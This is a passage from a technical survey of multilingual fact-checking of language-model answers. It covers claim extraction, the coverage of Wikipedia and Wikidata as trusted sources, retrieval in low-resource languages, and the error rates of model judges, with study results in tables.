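Their dataset covers Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, chosen as high-, medium- and low-resource languages. The models that Min and colleagues tested could not write acceptable biographies in Bengali, so GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote the texts. Each model received 100 names per language, varied by region and fame as in the English set.

Many of the answers were unusable. In Bengali, 40 of Gemini's 100 answers and 29 of GPT-4's were irrelevant. In Spanish, GPT-4 gave only one irrelevant answer but abstained 27 times. Two native speakers per language judged the claims in the relevant biographies, following Min and colleagues' guidelines. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.80 in Spanish and Bengali and 0.73 in Arabic.

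For a separate test of extraction, native speakers looked for errors in claims that three models had drawn from 175 to 192 sentences per language. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worked from a few examples. The third model was Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, which the researchers had fine-tuned on 42,000 sentences paired with claim lists. These pairs came from a machine translation of Min and colleagues' English data. The errors were:

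| | Should be split | Should be merged | Not in the answer | Duplicate | Missing information | Language error | Errors per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, GPT-3.5 | 24 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 14 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Spanish, Gemma | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Spanish, GPT-4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Arabic, GPT-3.5 | 22 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 13 | 3 | 0.28 |
| Arabic, Gemma | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 14 | 2 | 0.26 |
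| Arabic, GPT-4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Bengali, GPT-3.5 | 36 | 3 | 19 | 12 | 24 | 8 | 0.58 |
| Bengali, Gemma | 22 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Bengali, GPT-4 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.14 |

The most common fault is a claim that should have been split. It does moderate harm because two pieces of information are scored as one, so if one is false, the true one gets no credit. Missing information is harder to notice because a false statement that never becomes a claim cannot lower the score. Claims that are not in the answer are the most serious fault, since they raise or lower the model's score for something it did not write. GPT-3.5 produced none of these in Spanish but 19 in Bengali.

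These extractors are several generations old and their error rates are out of date, but the rates still show that a weak extractor can be less accurate in one language than in another. GPT-3.5 made more than twice as many errors per sentence in Bengali as in Spanish, while the fine-tuned Gemma made slightly fewer in Bengali. Gemma's result also suggests that machine translation could produce training examples for a native extractor instead of translating the answers under test.

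Some claims should not have been extracted. One Spanish example says only that the information may have been modified, which was the model's remark about its own answer. Kim and colleagues report that judge models often marked such remarks as supported. VeriScore's rule of extracting only verifiable claims was designed to exclude such remarks.

Shafayat and colleagues also briefly tried having GPT-3.5 extract claims from French and Korean answers without translating them. Native Korean speakers found the Korean claims reasonably good, but the researchers stayed with translation because NPM was not available in either language. Korean text also cost more to process, because providers charge by the token and models break Korean into more tokens.

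### From a foreign sentence straight to an English claim

Current models can translate and extract claims in one step. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted five English extraction methods to do this, adding "X-" to each name, and compared them in *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*. They wanted to find facts in French, Chinese and Azerbaijani Wikipedia biographies of women that the English versions lacked. All five methods ran on GPT-5.1, so differences between them come from how they organise the task.

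The test has 300 English sentences and 100 in each of the other three languages, split evenly between simple and dense. For each sentence, three annotators, who were native speakers of the non-English language they worked on, corrected a machine-made draft into a reference list of English claims. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, checked whether each extracted claim matched a reference claim exactly or in part. The scores below are F1 percentages, which here combine how well the extracted claims match the reference list with how much of that list they recover.

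| | English, exact | French, exact | Chinese, exact | Azerbaijani, exact | Average, exact | Average, exact or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Claimify | 72.4 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 66.8 | 71.2 | 73.7 |
| X-VeriScore | 46.9 | 52.9 | 42.9 | 55.1 | 49.5 | 68.3 |
| X-FactCheck-GPT | 43.7 | 49.9 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 46.9 | 57.3 |
| X-FActScore | 27.8 | 35.2 | 26.3 | 39.5 | 32.2 | 54.3 |
| X-DnDScore | 11.6 | 16.1 | 16.0 | 22.9 | 16.7 | 44.4 |

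The method made far more difference than the language. X-Claimify's exact score varied by seven points between languages, while the five methods differed by 56 points in Chinese alone. All five did better in French than in English. But the sentences are not translations of each other, so small differences between languages may come from the sentences chosen.

X-Claimify removes opinions from a sentence, translates the rest into English, fills in names and resolves pronouns from the surrounding text, and then splits the sentence into claims. If "they" has two plausible readings in context, it is instructed to skip the sentence rather than guess. X-DnDScore splits the sentence first and then adds context to each piece, which Song and colleagues believe copies the same details into several overlapping claims. X-FActScore has no explicit instruction to add context, so it may leave a dropped subject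 unresolved.

X-Claimify's lead is probably inflated, because annotators made the reference lists by correcting drafts from the Claimify pipeline running on the same GPT-5.1. The lists therefore started with its way of dividing sentences. When partial matches count, X-Claimify's average lead over X-VeriScore shrinks from 22 points to five. People also divide sentences differently from one another. Even when two annotators corrected the same drafts, the exact-match F1 between their lists (calculated slightly differently) ranged from 74 in Azerbaijani to 86 in French.

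Another limit is that the sentences come from encyclopedia articles that people wrote, and a model's answer in Azerbaijani may be less clear about who did what.

The three open models tested did less well than GPT-5.1 with the same method. The best one in each language trailed GPT-5.1's exact score by 3 points in French, 7 in Azerbaijani, 9 in English and 11 in Chinese. The best was Qwen3.6-27B in Azerbaijani and Gemma-4-31B in the other languages, so an evaluator who relies on open models would have to test them in each language.

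Song and colleagues also translated nine long biographies, three per language, and ran X-Claimify on GPT-5.1 over both the originals and the translations. When partial matches count, the claims from the best translations agreed with those from the originals at an F1 of 93.8 for French, 92.1 for Azerbaijani and 86.5 for Chinese. When only exact matches count, the best F1 scores were 49.0, 35.1 and 35.8. Translating first kept most of the information but changed how it was split into claims and worded.

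Part of that change would have happened without translation, given how much claim lists vary between runs on the same English text. The comparison does not show which route is more accurate, because it used the claims taken directly from the originals as the reference. The choice of translator did affect the scores. Two older systems built only for translation reached just 63.9 and 55.1 in Chinese, even when partial matches were counted.

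### When to use which route

None of these studies measured extraction errors on both routes for the same model-written answers, so the case for either route is indirect.

Translate-then-check is the better choice when the trusted source is in English, a strong translator exists for the language, and the evaluator needs averages rather than verdicts on single claims. It also lets the evaluator use a small extractor that works well only in English. The translator should see the whole answer, because a single sentence may not show who its subject is. Translating text into each language and back, as Multi-FAct does, gives a rough minimum for how much translation shifts scores in that language. If the scores for two languages differ by no more than that, the difference is weak evidence about the model.

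Working in the answer's own language is better when the source is also in that language, since translating the answer would mean translating the source too. It also suits answers full of local names and terms, and evaluations in which individual verdicts matter. Native speakers should first check the extractor on a sample from each language and count missing or invented claims. If no general model extracts claims well, fine-tuning a small one may help, as it did in Bengali.

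If a strong current model is available and the source is in English, extracting English claims directly from the original answer is the most promising option. The model can use the original wording and context to work out a dropped subject, and it can skip a sentence it cannot resolve. The evaluator should report how many sentences the model skips in each language, because skipping difficult sentences in Azerbaijani but not in French would make the Azerbaijani answers look better than they are.

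## Choosing a trusted source in each language and finding the evidence in it

Once an evaluator has a list of claims, it needs something to check them against, and that source limits the score. Let *p* be the share of an answer's claims that are true, and *c* the source's coverage, meaning the share of those true claims that it can confirm. If neither the source nor the judge makes mistakes, then

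$$\text{score} = p \times c$$

Suppose a model writes biographies in two languages, and 80% of its claims are true in each. If the source for the first language confirms 95% of the true claims, the model scores 76%. If the source for the second confirms 60%, it scores 48%. The 28-point gap comes entirely from the difference in how many true claims the sources confirm.

The score alone does not show whether *p* or *c* is low. Separating them requires finding out by other means which claims are true, then counting how many of those the source confirms. To collect the data for this, Kim and colleagues had native speakers judge claims from biographies of 32 people per language against the local Wikipedia, the English Wikipedia and the whole internet. The researchers treated the internet verdicts as correct. The last column below estimates *c* from the two scores and the rate at which the two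 sets of verdicts agreed.

| | Supported by the local Wikipedia article (%) | Supported by the internet (%) | Estimated coverage of the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Gemini Pro | 75.3 | 82.9 | 0.91 |
| Spanish, GPT-4 | 88.4 | 97.3 | 0.90 |
| Arabic, Gemini Pro | 60.9 | 69.2 | 0.87 |
| Arabic, GPT-4 | 81.9 | 90.5 | 0.90 |
| Bengali, Gemini Pro | 57.8 | 82.0 | 0.69 |
| Bengali, GPT-4 | 61.2 | 97.5 | 0.62 |

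GPT-4 was 27 points less accurate in Bengali than in Spanish when judged against Wikipedia, but equally accurate in both when judged against the internet. This difference is too large to ignore, even though the sample is small and the models are old.

Other articles in a local Wikipedia contain little of the information missing from a person's own article. For their larger set of biographies, Kim and colleagues let the annotators use the whole local Wikipedia instead of just the person's article. Scores rose by only two to four points, with the smallest gains in Bengali.

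### English Wikipedia or the local edition

Using English Wikipedia for every language holds coverage constant only if the subjects are the same, because English Wikipedia covers some people much better than others. Kim and colleagues divided their 32 people per language into four groups, according to whether they were popular or unpopular and local or international, and compared how often each Wikipedia edition led to the same verdicts as the internet.

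Spanish Wikipedia was more accurate than English Wikipedia on popular local people, but less accurate on unpopular international people. Arabic Wikipedia was also more accurate than the English edition on popular local people, but less accurate on international people, both popular and unpopular. English Wikipedia was more accurate than Bengali Wikipedia in all four groups, but it was less accurate on local people than on international ones. An evaluator who checks Bengali answers against English Wikipedia is therefore using the better of the two sources, but still underrates answers about Bengali subjects. Each group had an average of eight people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

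Article length explains part of the difference between editions. From a random sample of people in each edition, Shafayat and colleagues picked the 100 with the longest local articles who also had an English one. Even these local articles were much shorter than their English counterparts. The Spanish articles averaged 3,354 words (counted after translation into English) against 6,896, the Korean 1,521 against 5,144, and the Swahili 866 against 5,003. The shorter the local article, the more the score based on it differed from the score based on English Wikipedia.

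Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, took Wikipedia summaries of 485 well-known people in 19 languages, translated them into English and ran FActScore on them with English Wikipedia as the source. The English summaries were checked against themselves, so they should have scored 100%. They mostly scored between 90% and 100%, and the shortfall is the evaluator's error. Summaries in the other languages scored much lower.

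This test shows that the editions differ, but not which one is wrong. A Tamil article may score low because it contains errors, because the translation introduced some, or because it has true details that the English article lacks. The last case matters most for an evaluator, because a model that had learned those details from Tamil sources would lose points for them when graded against an English source.

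Chataigner and colleagues also scored the same model answers against both the English and local-language editions. In Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, French and Polish, the average score fell from 69.3% with the English edition to 58.5% with the local one. It fell from 61.3% to 47.8% in eight medium-resource languages, and from 47.6% to 44.4% in five low-resource ones. Claim extraction and judging also changed, because a small model had to do both in the local language. In the low-resource group, it found 53 claims per answer instead of 34. For English answers, the two conditions should be identical, but the scores differed by 1.5 points. The drops of 11 to 14 points in the first two groups are too large to be noise of that size, but poorer extraction and judging may have caused some of the decline.

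### Several editions together

An evaluator can also combine several editions, so that a claim passes if any of them supports it. How much this helps depends on how much the editions overlap. If one edition confirms 60% of the true claims and another independently confirms 50%, together they confirm 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 80%. If the second edition's article is a translation of part of the first's, together they still confirm only 60%.

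Shafayat and colleagues tested this on 157 people whose biographies Min and colleagues' annotators had already judged. GPT-3.5 translated the articles from eight other editions into English, and the pipeline checked the same claims against them. On their own, the French, Spanish and German editions gave scores closer to the human ones than the Arabic, Bengali, Chinese and Korean editions did. The Asian editions combined had an error of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than any of them alone and close to that of a single European edition. The European editions combined had an error near zero, and so did all eight editions together.

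That result is less reassuring because the human annotators had used English Wikipedia. An error near zero means that the joined editions gave about the same average score as English Wikipedia, perhaps because European articles share much of their content with English ones. The test could not give an edition credit for confirming a true claim that the English article omits. Joining editions also makes it more likely that some passage will seem to support a false claim, and in an average, such errors can offset those caused by missing coverage. The method is most useful for checking claims about people who have articles in several languages but none in English. It does not help with someone, such as a local politician, whose only article is three sentences long.

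### The open web

For Bengali, web search made by far the largest difference. Kim and colleagues gave Gemini Pro different kinds of evidence for judging claims from biographies written by GPT-4, then compared its verdicts with those of people using the internet. Gemini Pro agreed with them on 55.1% of the Bengali claims when it had eight passages from the local Wikipedia article, 65.7% with 20 passages, and 87.8% with Google Search. In Spanish, the figures were 74.0%, 78.5% and 89.9%.

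The judge also wrongly accepted more claims when it searched Google instead of Wikipedia. Annotators found no support on the internet for about 31% of the claims in Gemini's Arabic biographies. The judge wrongly accepted roughly 15% of these when it used Wikipedia passages and 37% when it used Google. In Spanish the share rose from 18% to 45%, and in Bengali from 3% to 19%.

Overall accuracy still improved because most claims were true, so web search prevented more wrong rejections of true claims than it added wrong acceptances of false ones. If the judge's error rates in Arabic stayed the same, web search would lead to more wrong verdicts than Wikipedia when fewer than about 64% of a model's claims were true. In Gemini's biographies, 69% were true, which is not far above that threshold. Open search is therefore riskiest for evaluating weak models, whose errors an evaluator most needs to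 catch.

Kim and colleagues also tried using a language model as a source. GPT-4 turned each claim into a question and wrote background text to answer it, and Gemini judged the claim using this text and the Wikipedia passages. This worked better than adding more Wikipedia passages in Spanish and Bengali, and slightly better than Google in Spanish. But nobody had checked the text, and GPT-4 was also one of the two models under test, so it could confirm its own mistakes. Only a small number of claims in GPT-4's own Spanish biographies, fewer than 3%, lacked internet support, but Gemini accepted over three quarters of them when GPT-4 supplied the background, compared with about a third when it had only eight Wikipedia passages.

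State propaganda on the web poses a similar problem, because a judge usually checks only whether a passage supports a claim, not who published it or why. If a state-run outlet falsely reports that a massacre was staged, and a model repeats this, a search in that outlet's language may return the report, and the claim passes. Where a government blocks or closes independent media, its own outlets may make up much of what a search finds, so the same false claim can fail in English and pass in the local language. A chatbot that searches the web may also have taken the claim from the same page the evaluator finds, in which case the check confirms only that the chatbot copied its source correctly.

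The false acceptances in Kim and colleagues' study do not measure this risk, because the study used biographies, and a judge can also accept a false claim after reading a page about someone else with the same name. An evaluator can measure the risk directly by recording the website behind each verdict and calculating the score with and without state-controlled outlets. A large difference would show that the result depends on them. Restricting the search to approved sites is safer, but it lowers coverage, and people who know the media in each language need to draw up the list. A list made for English news would leave little to search in Amharic.

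### Structured data

Wikidata records facts as statements with a subject, a property and a value, such as a person, "date of birth" and a date. The same statement serves all languages, so an evaluator who uses it avoids the differences in length between Wikipedia articles. A judge still needs text that supports the statement, and *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) provides it by linking 1.7 billion Wikidata statements to 3.01 billion pieces of evidence in 316 Wikipedia editions.

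For each statement, their software opens the subject's article in a given edition, looks for the value, and stores the exact position of any match. A match can be a link to the right entity, a matching field in the summary box beside the article, or a matching date, number or name in the text. In a manual check of 4,200 links, an estimated 92% were correct, ranging from 94% in the best-resourced group of languages to 88% in the least-resourced.

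Coverage varied far more than accuracy. When the subject had an article, the software found evidence 79% of the time in high-resource languages and 36% in low-resource ones. Part of this gap exists because the software misses more evidence in low-resource languages. Shen and colleagues estimate that it misses 17% of the evidence in the best-resourced group and 36% in the least-resourced, often because the article phrases the fact differently. A Yoruba article may therefore contain evidence for a statement even when FactNet has none. The top five languages account for 63.4% of the evidence in FactNet, and the bottom 200 account for 2.7%.

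Wikidata and Wikipedia are not fully independent either. Some Wikipedia editions fill their summary boxes from Wikidata, so a match between the two may come from a single record. Shen and colleagues recommend using only evidence from sentences when independence matters. In their fact-checking test, however, leaving out summary boxes and tables reduced the share of relevant evidence among the first five results from 83% to 71%.

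A database is most useful for names, dates, places and quantities. It may have no property for a claim such as "she kept bees", so many claims in a long answer would go unchecked. For quantities, it can show how wrong an answer is, whereas a judge that can only accept or reject would treat an error of 5 km and one of 500 km alike. Braslavski and colleagues compared the river lengths in model answers with those in Wikidata. GPT-5's typical error (the root mean square, which gives large errors more weight) was 51 km for the most viewed rivers and 99 km for the least viewed.

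### When sources disagree

Wikidata can also be wrong. In September 2025, it listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while English Wikipedia gave 156 miles. A model that answered 156 would be right according to Wikipedia but wrong by a factor of nearly 100 according to Wikidata. Disagreements between Wikipedia's language editions are harder to settle, because the communities that write them may dispute a border, a battle or a politician's record. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that their method of joining editions does not deal with contradictions.

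Combining editions can hide a dispute. Braslavski and colleagues' judge, for example, accepts a claim if at least one of the passages it receives supports the claim, even if others contradict it. If evaluators search only one edition, the verdict depends on which edition they choose, and readers of the score may not learn of the dispute.

The encyclopedia entry supported seven of the ten claims about Marta Lindqvist, contradicted the claims about her birth year and her leadership of the expedition, and did not mention that she kept bees. Suppose the Swedish edition confirms that she kept bees and gives her birth year as 1902, as the answer does, while the first entry gives 1904. With both sources, eight claims have undisputed support, one is contradicted and one is disputed. The score is 0.8 if the disputed claim fails and 0.9 if it passes. Reporting both scores is more informative than reporting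 one that depends on which entry the search returns.

A protocol can make such disputes visible but cannot settle them. The evaluator should state the source, its language and the date of the copy, and keep the passage used for each verdict. Claims that the source contradicts should be counted separately from claims it does not cover. If a model scores lower in Bengali than in Spanish and nearly all the additional failures are claims the source does not cover, poor coverage is a likely cause. If contradicted claims also increase, the model is probably making more mistakes.

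Evaluators can find some disputes automatically. FactNet flags statements that seem incompatible, such as two different birth dates for one person, and these flags affect 2.69% of its facts. About three quarters of the flags are correct, so they can help a human reviewer find disputes but cannot replace the review. For disputed political claims, the evaluator may have to report a separate score for each source, or leave the claims out and state how many were omitted.

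### Finding the right passage

A source can confirm a claim only if the search finds the right passage. Let *r* be the share of confirmable claims for which it does. The score then becomes

$$\text{score} = p \times c \times r$$

Adding material to a source can raise *c* and lower *r* at the same time. Braslavski and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. They checked answers about rivers, natural disasters and car models against three sets of evidence: the subject's own Wikipedia page, that page plus the top ten results of a Wikipedia search, and, for the least viewed subjects, an extended set that added the pages linking to the subject. In each case, the judge saw only the five highest-ranked passages for the claim.

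The extra pages do contain useful evidence. GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard brought heavy rainfall, which the storm's own page did not support but the search results did. Yet GPT-5's average scores rose in only one of six comparisons:

| | English, own page | English, with search results | Chinese, own page | Chinese, with search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
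| Disasters | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Cars | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The subject's own page was still in the collection, so the larger source contained all the evidence in the smaller one. The scores must have fallen because irrelevant passages took some of the five places or caused the judge to make mistakes. Braslavski and colleagues suspect that the system ranks Chinese passages poorly. In English, two smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, gained one to five points from the search results on the least viewed subjects, whose own pages are short. All three models lost points on the most viewed subjects.

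Pages that link to the subject's own page can help where names are ambiguous. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and a search for the name may return any of them, but a link leads to a specific one. GPT-5's Chinese answers about the least viewed rivers scored 0.35 with the river's own page, 0.27 with linking pages and 0.15 with search results. On disasters and cars, linking pages did no better than search results.

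In the table, GPT-5 also seems 17 to 26 points less accurate in Chinese than in English, even with only the subject's own page as evidence. Part of that gap comes from the evaluator. Braslavski and colleagues translated the human-checked English claims from FActScore, and the pages that support them, into Chinese. Their Chinese pipeline gave the claims a score of 53.9%, compared with 61.7% from the human verdicts. Chinese Wikipedia's thinner coverage did not cause this eight-point drop, because the evidence was translated from the English pages. The rest of the gap may come from that coverage, the model, or the different subjects in the two sets.

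Kim and colleagues tested search in nine languages. They translated FActScore's English claims and their source, then had a multilingual search model choose five passages per claim. They compared these with the five passages chosen by the original English search. The overlap was 67.7% in English, 66.1% in Spanish, 63.3% in Arabic, 61.5% in Hindi and 51.2% in Bengali.

These figures measure agreement between two search systems, and a passage that only one of them chose may still support the claim, which is why even English reaches only 67.7%. A more informative measure is how often the five passages included the one that the English search had ranked first, which was for 85.8% of the claims in English and 81.4% in Arabic, but only 51.8% in Bengali. Bengali evaluations therefore have a low *r* as well as a low *c*. Giving the judge more passages partly compensates for this, as the gain from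 eight to 20 passages showed.

### Cutting web pages into passages

Web pages are long and mix useful text with menus, quotations and background, so a search system has to cut them into passages. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SEEK*, cut them where the topic changes. At each possible break, their method compares the three sentences before it with the three after it. With **l** and **r** as the averages of the numerical representations of the two groups, the size of the shift is

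$$\Delta = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{l}, \mathbf{r})$$

The method smooths these values over neighbouring positions and splits the page where they are in the top 5%, with a slight overlap between consecutive passages. A multilingual search model then picks five passages for a judge that Kumar and colleagues had trained for the task.

The test of SEEK used X-FACT, which has claims from fact-checking websites in 25 languages and seven possible verdicts. Scores are macro-F1, which gives rare verdicts the same weight as common ones. For languages and websites that the judge had seen in training, the best score was 0.46 with the short snippets that a search engine returns, 0.65 with full pages cut into blocks of whole sentences, and 0.67 with SEEK. Fetching the full page made a large difference here, while SEEK's way of cutting it added little. For unseen languages and websites, every method did badly,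 with best scores of 0.22, 0.25 and 0.30 respectively.

On RU22FACT, a set of claims about the Russia–Ukraine war in four languages, SEEK reached 0.90, compared with 0.79 for a simpler method that also looks for topic changes. These gains may not carry over to checking ordinary model answers. Many of the pages are fact-checking articles that state the verdict on the claim, and a longer, coherent passage is more likely to include that verdict. An encyclopedia article rarely states a verdict on a claim.

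Kumar and colleagues also translated all the claims and pages into English before searching. This changed little on RU22FACT or for familiar languages, but it raised the best result for unseen languages from 0.30 to 0.37. They used a different search model for the English text, so the gain may not come entirely from translation. Evaluators still have reason to try translation when their search model handles a language poorly.

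### Search and verification in ten African languages

*AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested the steps separately in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, with English for comparison. People wrote its more than 18,000 claims, so the results are weak evidence of how well a system would handle claims from model answers. Each claim is labelled supported, refuted, or not enough information. Annotators agreed well on all three labels (kappa between 0.74 and 0.83), so people with the document in front of them can reliably tell claims it contradicts from claims it doesn't cover.

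The health part uses World Health Organization articles that people translated from English, so the claims and documents are the same in every language. The culture and news part uses local Wikipedia and news articles, with different claims in each language. The researchers scored search from 0 to 1, giving higher scores when relevant documents appeared nearer the top of the first ten results. On culture and news, the best model scored 0.74 in English and averaged 0.53 across the African languages, from 0.45 in Zulu to 0.63 in Igbo.

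On health, the best model scored only 0.30 in English and 0.22 in the African languages. This task was harder because each claim had a relevant document in all 11 languages and the model had to find them all. When only documents in the claim's own language counted, scores were two to three times as high. The search models were poor at matching a claim in one language with a document in another. An evaluator who checks Yoruba claims against an English source needs a model that can do this. Translating the claim before the search avoids the problem if the translation is good.

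The next test gave the system the right document and asked for the sentences that support or refute the claim. On the parallel health texts, the model that did best in the African languages averaged 0.41 in those languages and 0.74 in English, on a similar scale that covers only the first three results. Since the content is the same, the gap comes from the language or the translation. Annotators wrote the English claims from the English documents and probably reused some of their words, while translators may have translated the same word differently in the claim and the document. On culture and news, where annotators wrote each claim in the language of its document, plain word matching had the highest average in the African languages, at 0.54, ahead of all the neural models. It scored 0.80 in Shona, higher than in English.

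To test verification, Azime and colleagues gave language models the claim and the whole document. In some runs they also included the evidence sentences that annotators had marked. Without worked examples, most open models were right about a third of the time in the African languages, which is no better than guessing among three labels. Gemma 3 27B was right close to 60% of the time. Three worked examples raised the accuracy of AfriqueQwen-14B, a model built for African languages, from 34% to 77%, so its low score was not because it couldn't read the text.

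Marking the evidence sentences made little or no consistent difference to models without further training. After training on about 2,300 claims, AfriqueQwen-14B averaged 47% on health claims with the document alone and 60% with the evidence marked, but it scored about 50% on culture and news either way. The verdict therefore still depends on whether the judge can use the evidence, even when it has the right document and sentence.

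## Deciding whether the source supports a claim: model judges and human judges

The judge receives a claim, the passages that the search found, and instructions for deciding whether the passages support the claim. In a multilingual evaluation, each of these may be in a different language. Suppose an answer in Spanish includes the claim that Marta Lindqvist led an expedition to Iceland, but a passage from the trusted source, a Swedish encyclopedia, names Anna Berg as the leader. A judge with English instructions has to recognise that the Swedish passage contradicts the Spanish claim.

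A judge can wrongly reject a claim that the passages support, or wrongly accept one that they do not. (A judge that looks at an image instead of passages can make the same two errors.) Let *s* be the share of claims that the passages really support, *a* the share of these that the judge rejects, and *b* the share of the other claims that it accepts. Then

$$\text{score} = s(1-a) + (1-s)b$$

Suppose the passages support 70% of a model's claims in both English and Korean. In English, the judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims and accepts 10% of unsupported ones, so the model scores 0.695. In Korean, the two rates are 25% and 55%, and the model scores 0.69. Both scores are close to the true 0.7, but the judge is wrong about 34% of the Korean claims and only 6.5% of the English ones. The Korean errors nearly cancel out only when the share of supported claims is close to 70%. If the passages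 support 40% of a weaker model's claims in both languages, the same judge gives it 0.44 in English and 0.63 in Korean.

An evaluator therefore needs to know both of the judge's error rates in every language, not just how its average score compares with a human one. The evaluator can then also use those rates to correct the score.

### Judges that rely on what they already know

In 2024, Kim and colleagues compared four model judges with native speakers on biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali. GPT-4's scores were well above the human ones, and Gemini Pro 1.0's were below them. GPT-3.5's scores were too high in Spanish and Arabic but close to the human ones in Bengali. Mistral's were close in Spanish and Arabic but far too low in Bengali, which a check in Spanish alone would not have revealed.

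The researchers then examined 180 disagreements between each of the two stronger judges and the native speakers. GPT-4's verdict did not follow from the passages in 132 cases. In 100 of these, the claim was true according to some other source, so GPT-4 had apparently used its own knowledge. Gemini Pro did this less often (35 cases). More often than GPT-4, it made errors because the search had missed the right passage (33) or the evidence was in a table (32).

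GPT-4's reliance on memory can help an evaluator who wants to know whether claims are true, because it fills gaps in a small encyclopedia. But the score then no longer measures whether a named source supports the claims, and other evaluators cannot trace the verdict to a passage. A judge that relies on memory may also approve false claims that it learned from the same web pages as the model under test.

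Kim and colleagues also translated the claims and the Wikipedia text into English and ran the judges again. GPT-3.5 and Mistral became more accurate in Arabic and Bengali, and so did Gemini Pro in Bengali. GPT-4 became less accurate on Gemini's biographies in all three languages. The search also ran in English, so some of the gains may have come from finding better passages. Translation also contributed to overly high scores from GPT-3.5 and Mistral in Arabic and Bengali, even though more of their individual verdicts were right.

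### Does a judge give the same verdict in every language?

A judge should give the same verdict on the same content whatever the language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, a model trained specifically for multilingual use. The tests covered 25 languages and five tasks: answering questions about a passage, mathematics, translation, summarisation and dialogue. Each task used parallel data, which has the same content in different languages. The judges evaluated the datasets' own reference answers, which were all correct, so a perfect judge would have accepted every one.

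Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement among several raters. They treated a model's verdicts in each language as those of a separate rater. If *P* is the share of pairs of raters that agree, averaged over the items, and *P_e* is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Fu and Liu report an average agreement of about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the values in their main table average 0.24 when the judges answered "correct" or "incorrect", and 0.17 when they gave grades from 1 to 5.

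A judge with a kappa of 0.3 can still agree with itself on most items, because chance agreement (*P_e*) is very high when nearly every verdict is the same. If a judge answers "correct" in a share *q* of cases, *P_e* is *q*² + (1 − *q*)². GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers about passages, so *P_e* is about 0.95, and its kappa of only 0.14 corresponds to the same verdict in about 96% of language pairs. GPT-4o had a higher kappa of 0.54 on summaries, where it accepted 66% of the items, but its verdicts matched in only about 79% of pairs. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) also warns that kappa falls towards zero on such one-sided data despite substantial agreement.

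The share of correct answers that a judge rejects is easier to interpret. On the questions about a passage, the task closest to claim checking, it ranged from 2% for GPT-3.5 to 21% for Llama 3.3, with GPT-4o at 8%. The low figure for GPT-3.5 does not show that it was the best judge, because a judge that accepted every answer would have scored perfectly, and the study could not measure how often the judges accept false answers.

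Verdicts in European languages such as Spanish and German were generally more consistent with the English verdicts than those in low-resource languages. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Qwen 2.5 showed no steady trend between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and on translation its 14-billion version had a higher kappa than the 72-billion one. Aya's multilingual training brought no noticeable advantage either.

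### Rejecting false statements

In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 facts from Wikidata and made four false versions of each by replacing the subject or the object with either a random entry or a more plausible one. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned the true and false versions into sentences in English, five other European languages, Korean and Japanese. Five models then had to answer "true" or "false" without seeing any evidence. The table gives the percentage of statements they got right, with the four kinds of false statement averaged and unclear responses counted as wrong.

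| | True statements, English | True statements, Korean | False statements, English | False statements, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80 | 88 | 72 | 27 |
| Mistral Nemo | 79 | 76 | 75 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 | 67 | 84 | 84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61 | 40 | 84 | 90 |
| Qwen3 14B | 58 | 22 | 68 | 77 |

Llama accepted more of the true statements in Korean than in English, but it also accepted nearly three quarters of the false Korean ones. A test with only true statements, like Fu and Liu's, would have made it look like a better judge of Korean than of English. The Qwen models, by contrast, rejected false statements more often in Korean than in English, but they also failed to accept most of the true Korean ones. Results in Japanese were similar.

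The models rejected plausible falsehoods at least as well as random ones in 59 of 80 comparisons, although one would expect random ones to be easier. Park and colleagues suspect that the models respond to how familiar a combination of names is instead of checking the fact. They acknowledge that their measure of plausibility is imperfect.

The test counted a statement as false if Wikidata did not contain it, but Wikidata is incomplete, so a few of these statements may be true. Gemini also wrote the sentences, which may have helped it judge them, and the researchers could check them in only four of the eight languages. These problems could distort the results, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as large as Llama's. Limited training in Korean and Japanese might explain it, since Llama 3.1 does not officially support either language.

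These error rates do not apply directly to claim checking, because a judge that can read the relevant passage should do better than one working from memory. They matter most for judges that fall back on memory, as GPT-4 did. If such a judge tends to answer "true" in Korean, it will overrate every model's Korean answers and inflate the weakest models' scores the most.

### When the evidence is altered

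In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) tested how two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, respond to poor evidence. The test used 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian. The evidence was the fact-checking article about each claim, from which GPT-4o-mini had removed any sentences that gave away the verdict.

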